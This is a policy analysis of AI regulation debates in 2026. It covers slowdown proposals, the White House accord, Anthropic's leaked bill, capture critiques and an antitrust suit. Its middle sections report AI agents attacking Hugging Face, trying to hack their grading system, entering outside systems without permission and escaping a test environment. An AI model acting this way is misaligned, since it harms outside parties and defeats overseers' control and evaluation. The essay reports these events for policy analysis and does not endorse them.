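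In 2025, OpenAI asked Washington and California to accept voluntary cooperation in place of state rules, which fits the second description well. But developers' voluntary practices have also led to binding law in California and New York. A company's purpose is also hard to prove from the technique. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents protects people even if the company's lobbyists cite it as a reason not to legislate.

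Federal agencies have to accept written comments on proposed rules, a channel that outsiders can examine in bulk. Legal scholars worry about "information capture", in which companies submit so much technical material that regulators come to depend on it. To look for signs of this, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related rules and requests for information from ten agencies. Removing very short attachments, duplicates and files without usable text left 2,664. They used a language model to extract every source that a comment cited and checked the model's accuracy against documents they had annotated by hand.

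The results were the opposite of what the theory of information capture suggests. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while comments of the same length from civil society groups and universities cited between nine and ten (2.3 and 2.4 times as many, respectively). Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may be leaving the legal argument to their associations.

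Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work. Over half of all the organisations did so at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55% of self-citations. Of those 38, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses. When businesses cited themselves, 64% of the works were preprints, which had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not a means of information capture. This is fair for the sources that comments cite, but a developer's greatest advantage is its unpublished knowledge. OpenAI can tell an agency, without citing anything, that a proposed test is impractical, and the agency may have no way to check. The study also could not measure whether comments changed any rules. The earlier research it cites is mixed. Some studies found that businesses have disproportionate influence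 on final rules, while Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments accompanied no change in the binding text.

### What the public wants

Most Americans favour AI safety rules, at least when a pollster offers them as a choice. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. 80% chose to keep the rules and 9% chose faster development. Because the question combined safety with data security, the results don't distinguish people who fear a catastrophe from people who want their medical records kept private.

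In a Pew Research Center survey (2025), 58% of respondents worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. But 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use it responsibly. People who distrust both might want someone else to check AI systems, and in the Gallup survey 72% thought independent experts should test them for safety, far more than chose the government or the companies.

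In September 2026, a CNN poll described by Rouhandeh found that more than 75% of Americans still had fears and concerns about the growth of AI, and seven in ten opposed building data centres locally. Respondents may have been thinking of their electricity bills or jobs, so the poll is poor evidence of support for a law on biological weapons or loss of control.

None of these questions was about whether Washington should override the states. A person who wants strict rules could prefer one strong federal law to fifty weak ones, or California's law to a federal promise. The surveys do give a rough idea of what the public wants, which anyone alleging capture needs to establish first. Congress's failure to pass safety rules that 80% of people say they favour could be due to capture by the companies that lobbied against them. It could also be because few voters choose a candidate based on AI safety.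 The polls and the November results are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

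## The 2026 requests for binding limits and the White House accord

In September 2026 the heads of several leading developers said that AI was improving too fast and asked governments to help them slow it down. Their earlier requests had mostly concerned future models or the publication of safety policies. Amodei (2026) had already conceded in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that these requests were not enough. He wrote that Anthropic and other safety advocates had asked for transparency laws and export controls on chips because those "felt like all that was possible".

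### What changed over the summer

One reason for the change was AI's growing role in building AI. By June, according to Amodei, models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. A model that speeds up research helps its developer build a better model sooner, which speeds up research further. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. It leaves people less and less time to study each model before its successor arrives.

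*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately. It said that competition discouraged any single company or country from slowing down, and that nobody yet had the means to slow everyone together. Because the statement asked only for those means, employees could sign it without wanting a slowdown that year.

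The other reason was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares them to a "fanatically devoted collective". Agents sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed, and they tried to hack the system grading their work. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

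That date is only Amodei's guess, but OpenAI was not the only company with this problem. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering outside systems without permission, and that Meta had disclosed an incident during testing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, a lack of scientific knowledge was not OpenAI's only problem, and an outsider who knew of the warnings and had the power to act on them might have prevented the attack.

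### Amodei's plan for a slower frontier

On 12 September Amodei proposed that developers improve their models' capabilities more slowly, without stopping training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in March 2023 made little sense at the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but governments could have used extra time in 2023 to write laws and train inspectors, which does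 not require a capable model to experiment on.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which developers and governments needn't take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from an outside body, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents, and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished models.
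- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some such agreements would be legally risky without government support, and customers soon sued several developers over the talk of a joint slowdown.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

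Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. Evaluators inside a company can notice what its own report leaves out, which METR's October reviewers had little chance to do. Embedded evaluators will still depend on employees who are willing to talk to them.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds a dangerous practice at Anthropic can report it, but Anthropic can ignore the report or end the arrangement. This objection is correct about voluntary arrangements, but Amodei also wanted governments to require the same access at every frontier company. Such a law would stop companies from removing their evaluators,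 but it would also need penalties for companies that ignored them.

By that evening the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had publicly backed Amodei, according to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train AI models, had argued against a slowdown two days earlier.

OpenAI called for US-led technical standards the same month. According to ABC News, its representatives told reporters that they had discussed a pause in development with Anthropic, Google and others, and that the labs needed independent auditors if the government would not regulate. Those auditors would have needed standards to check against. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), had already found that the main requirements in OpenAI's June blueprint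 for a federal law, such as tests for severe risks and outside audits, also depend on earlier steps, which the blueprint does not mention. For example, nobody can usefully compare two developers' tests for biological weapons before deciding what a good test is.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed that companies with frontier models should have four layers of control:

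1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that it doesn't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

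These layers go further than the 2023 White House commitments, which included outside testing of models but not an outside audit of the company's controls. But three of the four layers are inside the company, and the company would presumably choose the outside auditor.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, which allowed people with opposite aims to welcome the accord. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who was still advising Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

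The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This gives them more control than they had over Europe's code, which independent experts drafted. The nuclear utilities also helped write their own standards, but INPO was backed by a regulator that could impose penalties, while a developer that breaks the accord faces no penalty.

An earlier agreement was even harder for outsiders to judge. In August, the White House and leading AI companies had agreed on a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the government did not publish the framework and that smaller labs objected. A company can't prepare for a rule it hasn't seen, and a private standard known to the largest companies may give them a bigger advantage than a published law that exempts small firms would.

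On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the call set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had also been circulating its own bill in Congress, and in October *Politico* obtained the confidential draft. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The bill would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack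 or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department and reported any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could have paid these evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would also have overridden some state AI laws.

The word "imminent" matters most. If a model could help someone develop a weapon over two years, the danger would be foreseeable, but the developer's lawyers could argue that it wasn't imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's bill and thought it arguably made a dangerous release harder to prevent than before. In June, the government had shown that it could act without a new law. Parekh recounts that it took Anthropic's best models off the market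 for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to want a high bar for blocking a model.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said legislators had wanted to see the company's existing policy proposals written as a bill, and that the draft left out some ideas, such as those in the September essay, because they were too new. Mowshowitz was not reassured, since a draft gives legislators a starting point for negotiation even if its sponsor wants more.

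Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the leak put Anthropic on the defensive. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), some safety advocates were "viscerally angry", and Anthropic promised to revise the draft. The leaked draft supports the company's critics more than anything in its essays does, because it shows what Anthropic asked for when it expected only legislators to read the text.

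### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports them in more detail:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it begins to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. It also discloses serious incidents.
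2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block the release of a model, and even its training or internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. It must follow a defined procedure, so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions.
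3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives them roughly the access an employee has.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After training a significantly more capable model, a company waits before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law moderates the rate at which capabilities advance across the whole industry.

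The first two principles would cover unreleased models, where the Hugging Face attack began and where the EU's and California's laws are weak.

Amodei also wanted a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" for state laws in most areas. He said that complying with it should not protect a company from liability, a position that could cost Anthropic a lot of money. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages and agrees with them in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

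| | Anthropic's draft bill, leaked in October | Amodei's essay of 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| When the government may block a model | If it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one of three causes | If it poses an unacceptable risk to the public |
| Who tests models | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Government agencies or organisations they license |
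| State laws | Overrides some | Leaves states free to go further in most areas |

The November position is much stricter. Anthropic may have changed its mind in response to criticism, or the draft may never have reflected what Amodei wanted. The next text Anthropic gives Congress will be better evidence than either essay, because legislators vote on the wording of a bill.

On the same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman warned that people might be unable to control an AI system far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes these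 as limits for AI labs to agree on. A lab could break such an agreement unless a law enforced it.

OpenAI's plan limits how capable a model may become, while Amodei's fifth principle limits how quickly its capabilities may grow. With only a speed limit, a company can eventually build a model of any capability. A limit on capability holds until somebody proves that the safeguards work, but it is harder to define. Models are already better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so a comparison with people depends on which tasks lawmakers choose.

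In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector can measure computing power without first deciding how dangerous a model is. Lifland still supports Amodei's first three principles and thinks the government should be able to block a model, even though the science of risk assessment is too weak to prevent disputes over its decisions.

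### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks had been attacking Amodei's proposals since at least August, when he accused him of trying to create a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. In the autumn he objected mainly to the cost for small companies. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, quote his response to the November essay, which he called obvious "regulatory capture". He wrote that a large lab can absorb the fixed cost of tests and audits, especially if it sells a single family of models. But businesses increasingly use many small models customised for particular purposes. The arithmetic is the same as for OpenAI's licensing proposal, except that the cost also depends on the number of models. If the law required a separate audit for each model, a small firm that built 30 models would pay for 30 audits.

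Sacks also criticised the compute threshold in Anthropic's October draft, which treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his point that the threshold is about a hundredth of the computation used to train the leading models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces an October post in which he predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He added that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies".

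Given that concession, much of the dispute is about which companies the law should cover. Congress could set the threshold at 10²⁷ operations, exempt companies with low revenue (as SB 53 largely does), or exempt firms that adapt someone else's model, without giving up any of Amodei's five principles.

Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. They are right, but a law covering all those models would burden many small companies, so their reply doesn't answer Sacks. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a "DMV for AI"*, points out that many industries thrive under safety regulation and that licensing does not necessarily lead to capture. Capture is therefore not inevitable, but Congress would still have to check the details of each bill for it.

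In September, Sacks also objected that AI companies do not need the government's permission to slow down, and asked why they were seeking it (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Amodei answers that one careless company can put the public at risk even if all the others behave well, and that only a law can prevent this. Anthropic had given a similar reason in February for dropping its promise to pause. Sacks's question is still fair for measures that a company can take alone without giving up much, and Anthropic did invite evaluators in without waiting for Congress.

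Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. A slowdown confined to the United States could help Chinese developers catch up, but this has no bearing on whether the danger is real. According to Amodei, Trump's own White House took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which seems inconsistent with calling the risks a hoax.

Amodei's plan for staying ahead of China combines rules at home with export controls on chips, limits on Chinese access to foreign data centres, better protection of model weights, and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. Lifland doubts that this will be enough, and thinks the United States would probably need an agreement with China, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and the American lead is much shorter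 than that.

In a September story carried by ABC News, the Associated Press found a motive in the timing, noting that the companies had political goals to achieve before the midterm elections and that their investors stood to make money from stock market listings. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, had resigned that month and called for a pause, and the Associated Press reported that the companies treated this as a chance to advertise their own safety work and present themselves as cautious market leaders. The story also included Sarah Shoker's complaint that they were diverting attention from present harms. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. This is true, and Amodei's testimony of July 2023 came long before any of the companies was selling shares to the public.

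Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A limit on everyone's progress could help the leader stay ahead. However, the proposed waiting period would be hardest on whichever company had just trained the most capable model, since its rivals could continue using their older ones. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but thinks the industry should not police itself either way. Amodei agrees, at least in writing, that nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

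Anthropic warned investors in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while describing a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The warning is weak evidence of sincerity, since companies list nearly every conceivable risk in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, but it is also unlikely to be a sales pitch.

### What the companies gave up

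In mid-September TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that nobody had said which forthcoming model the new caution would delay. OpenAI could point to its August pause in training, which was a real sacrifice but followed an embarrassing security failure. Altman then said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay would have been a bigger sacrifice if the company had needed the money, but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing that autumn.

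On 30 November Anthropic announced two measures of its own. It had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

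Forecasters then estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland's group used a mathematical model of how AI might speed up its own development. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, so the two sets of results are not independent.

| Measure | Estimate | What it delays | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
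| 14-day wait after every model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait after every model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-to-90-day wait after every model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait after every model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The pretraining delay gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues during it. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, and all these figures are uncertain.

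A waiting period has a similar weakness, since researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model makes research 1.8 times as fast as people working alone, and the new one makes it twice as fast. During a 60-day wait, the company does 108 days' worth of unassisted research instead of 120, and it can make up the missing 12 in 6 days once it starts using the new model. If the new model instead made research 3.6 times as fast, the company would fall 108 days' worth behind and need 30 days to catch up. The wait therefore slows research most when each model is far better than the last, which is also when it would be most useful.

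None of this is enough by Amodei's own standard. He had hoped for an extra year or two, and Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would add about four months. His fifth principle might make up the difference, but he has not said how low the limit should be. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticised the 14 days much more harshly. He compares the industry to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the only safe course is to stop.

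The cost did not seem to alarm investors either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*, citing Reuters). One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as the price had dipped below its initial level the week before, but investors who expected serious losses from the delay would probably have sold.

The companies also faced pressure from their own staff. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting by their colleague Madison Mills that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees thought the companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. A modest delay may have been partly meant to keep those employees from leaving.

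These sacrifices are large enough to count against the theory that the warnings are only marketing, since a company that thought the danger was imaginary would have little reason to halt training on its best models. But the sacrifices are small compared with the slowdown Amodei says the world needs, and no developer has offered to slow down that much alone.

### No federal law yet

VandeHei and Allen reported that by 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and "no real enforcement". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception of his latest proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. That description fits Republican Washington better than it fits the industry. On the day the essay appeared, Demis Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Microsoft's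 head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

The Democrats who take over Congress in January have promised to make AI a priority. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told *Newsweek* that Republicans had seen the consequences of inaction and might cooperate on safety. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expected Trump, who has called the danger a hoax, to veto anything that passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so a binding law would need either many Republican votes or a president willing to sign it.

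## The antitrust lawsuit over a coordinated slowdown

On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they filed in federal court in northern California and want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. The case raises the question of how far antitrust law lets developers coordinate their decisions.

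### Why an agreement to go slower can be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts judge most agreements between competitors by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But a few kinds are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them. Agreements to limit output are the classic example, and a joint pause looks much like one, because competitors would promise each other not to develop or release products.

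Buyers lose from an agreement to slow down even if prices stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would be worth an extra $10 a month to each of 50 million subscribers. If the companies agree to release it six months late, each subscriber loses $60 and together they lose $3 billion. Their loss is the same even if the companies agreed to the delay to save lives rather than money. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, so the companies could owe $9 billion.

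Now suppose the delay also cuts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. That is worth $10 billion, so society has a net gain of $7 billion. But most of the people protected are not subscribers, and a court applying the rule of reason asks mainly what an agreement does to competition. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders, but few company lawyers would want to risk years of litigation to test this.

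Agreeing on a safety standard usually carries less antitrust risk than agreeing on a pace. If four developers adopt the same test for biological risks, each can still release its models whenever it likes. The standard limits output if they also promise one another to hold back any model that fails. It could also exclude competitors, for instance if the four persuaded cloud companies to refuse service to anyone who hadn't adopted it.

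### What the subscribers have to prove

The plaintiffs say the companies coordinated mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him. They trace the coordination back to July, when employees of several labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They say the "shortcut" of agreeing among themselves to slow down was illegal, but they don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between profit-seeking companies govern its safety.

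Four executives can say the same thing in public without having agreed to do anything. If Google delays a model because it thinks the model is dangerous, or because it expects Anthropic to delay one too, it hasn't promised anyone anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet subscribers sued regional phone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court ruled against the subscribers because similar behaviour, without more facts suggesting an agreement, was not enough for the case to proceed. But companies can break the law without signing a contract, and a public offer followed by public acceptances could amount to an agreement if the terms were clear.

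The terms were not clear on 12 September. Amodei's essay gave no date, no limit on capabilities and no model to delay. In it he asked the government to "at least enable" talks between the labs, which suggests he did not think they had a deal. The July statement is weaker evidence still, because it was signed by employees rather than companies, and they were asking the government to act. In September, OpenAI's representatives told reporters that the company had discussed a pause with Anthropic, Google and others, which may be the plaintiffs' best evidence. Discussing a pause is not agreeing to one, but it gives the plaintiffs a reason to ask for the companies' messages.

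The actual slowdowns look like separate decisions. OpenAI paused some work in August, before the essay. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) carries a late-September headline about a second pause in training, after OpenAI's agents had again escaped a secure test environment. Anthropic announced a six-week delay in November. The subscribers would also have to show that an agreement harmed them, which will be hard unless they can name a model that would otherwise have been released sooner.

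By early December there were no reports of a ruling or a settlement. The suit looks weak on the public evidence, but it can still discourage cooperation, because every later meeting between the companies may give the plaintiffs more evidence.

### Whether the law is blocking safety work

Lawyers had described this fear for some time before the suit. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes congressional testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' safety association. Its members worry about Chinese labs distilling American models, but Meserole said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. The International Center for Law & Economics says that OpenAI and Anthropic used only already public models in their joint 2025 evaluation, and that antitrust worries may have kept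 them from sharing unreleased ones.

These examples come mostly from companies and from people who want the law changed. OpenAI has many other reasons to keep an unreleased model away from Anthropic, and Just Security concedes that competition and personal rivalries also limit cooperation. Meserole's testimony is harder to explain by competition or rivalry, because the members all lose from distillation and would gain by fighting it together.

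### The Banks and Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026 senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to remove some of this risk. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presented it as a defence against Chinese espionage, but the text, U.S. Congress' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), goes much further. It would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law:

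- exchanging information or assistance about certain AI security risks
- agreeing to delay or limit the release, use, training or development of AI in order to reduce those risks

The risks include help with biological and other weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, AI that people can no longer monitor or switch off, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. AI that improves itself in a way that makes any of these likely also counts. The second exemption could therefore cover much of the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September.

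The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did had another purpose. Before starting an agreed delay, they would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. The attorney general could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their purpose, or if the delay was likely to increase the overall risk. Subscribers could still sue over anything outside the exemption.

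Just Security considers abuse "highly unlikely" with these safeguards, though its article discloses that the writers' organisation, the Law Reform Institute, advised the sponsors. The burden of proof is a serious safeguard, but the bill has gaps elsewhere. Companies would only have to notify the Justice Department, not wait for its approval, and the department would have to keep the notices secret. A subscriber might never find out that a model was late because of an agreement, and so would have no reason to sue. The exemption for sharing information excludes price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts, but the bill has no matching clause for agreed delays. A company that used a delay to keep prices up would still fail the test of purpose if somebody discovered what it was doing.

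The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists as supporters Google, now a defendant in the subscribers' suit, and Encode, one of the advocacy groups that sponsored SB 53. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who drafted the June bill on preemption, are co-sponsors of the House version, according to U.S. Congress records. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had also tried to attach a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. The Banks and Schiff bill will expire in January unless Congress passes it first.

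### Waivers, guidance and go-betweens

In September Amodei, who expected some coordination to need government support, asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which officials would not have to join. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. Altman is right about anything a company can do alone, such as inviting in outside evaluators. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law also leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. But Amodei's caution seems better founded when it comes to a binding agreement to slow down.

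Officials were suspicious of the request. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption. By October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, not just conversations. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Ferguson's objection isn't decisive. A company that wants a law but doesn't expect Congress to pass one could sincerely ask for an exemption as second best, though a company that wanted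 a cartel would make the same request.

An easier remedy is for the Justice Department and the FTC to explain which kinds of cooperation between competitors they consider legal. They withdrew their general guidelines on the subject in late 2024 and, as ProMarket notes, asked the public in February 2026 what should replace them. Andreessen Horowitz replied (a16z, 2026) that unclear rules are hardest on small companies, because an investigation can be ruinously expensive even for a firm that has done nothing wrong.

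Cybersecurity provides a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained nervous, and in 2015 Congress wrote a specific exemption into law. Guidance would also leave AI companies exposed, because it describes when federal officials will sue but doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Even a formal promise from the Justice Department not to sue would not have prevented the September suit, because subscribers brought it.

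In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether an agreed slowdown needs special protection. One answer it suggested was that no exemption is needed, because existing principles are enough to identify genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. The chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) describes the experts as weighing whether safety cooperation fits within existing law or requires clearer guidance from regulators, neither of which would be a new exemption. The chamber chose the experts and suggested two ways to frame an answer, so this was not a survey of the profession, though its regular panel includes former leaders of both federal antitrust agencies.

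Companies could also communicate through an intermediary. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that a government agency or private governance body has to pass safety information between developers, because direct sharing is legally risky. This should work well for facts. If OpenAI finds a new way to trick models into helping with nerve agents, the intermediary can warn Google without revealing OpenAI's release plans. Coordinating a pause through an intermediary is more difficult. Felstead discusses a scheme in which each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests its models and triggers a pause when one fails. That is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

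### Telling restraint from a cartel

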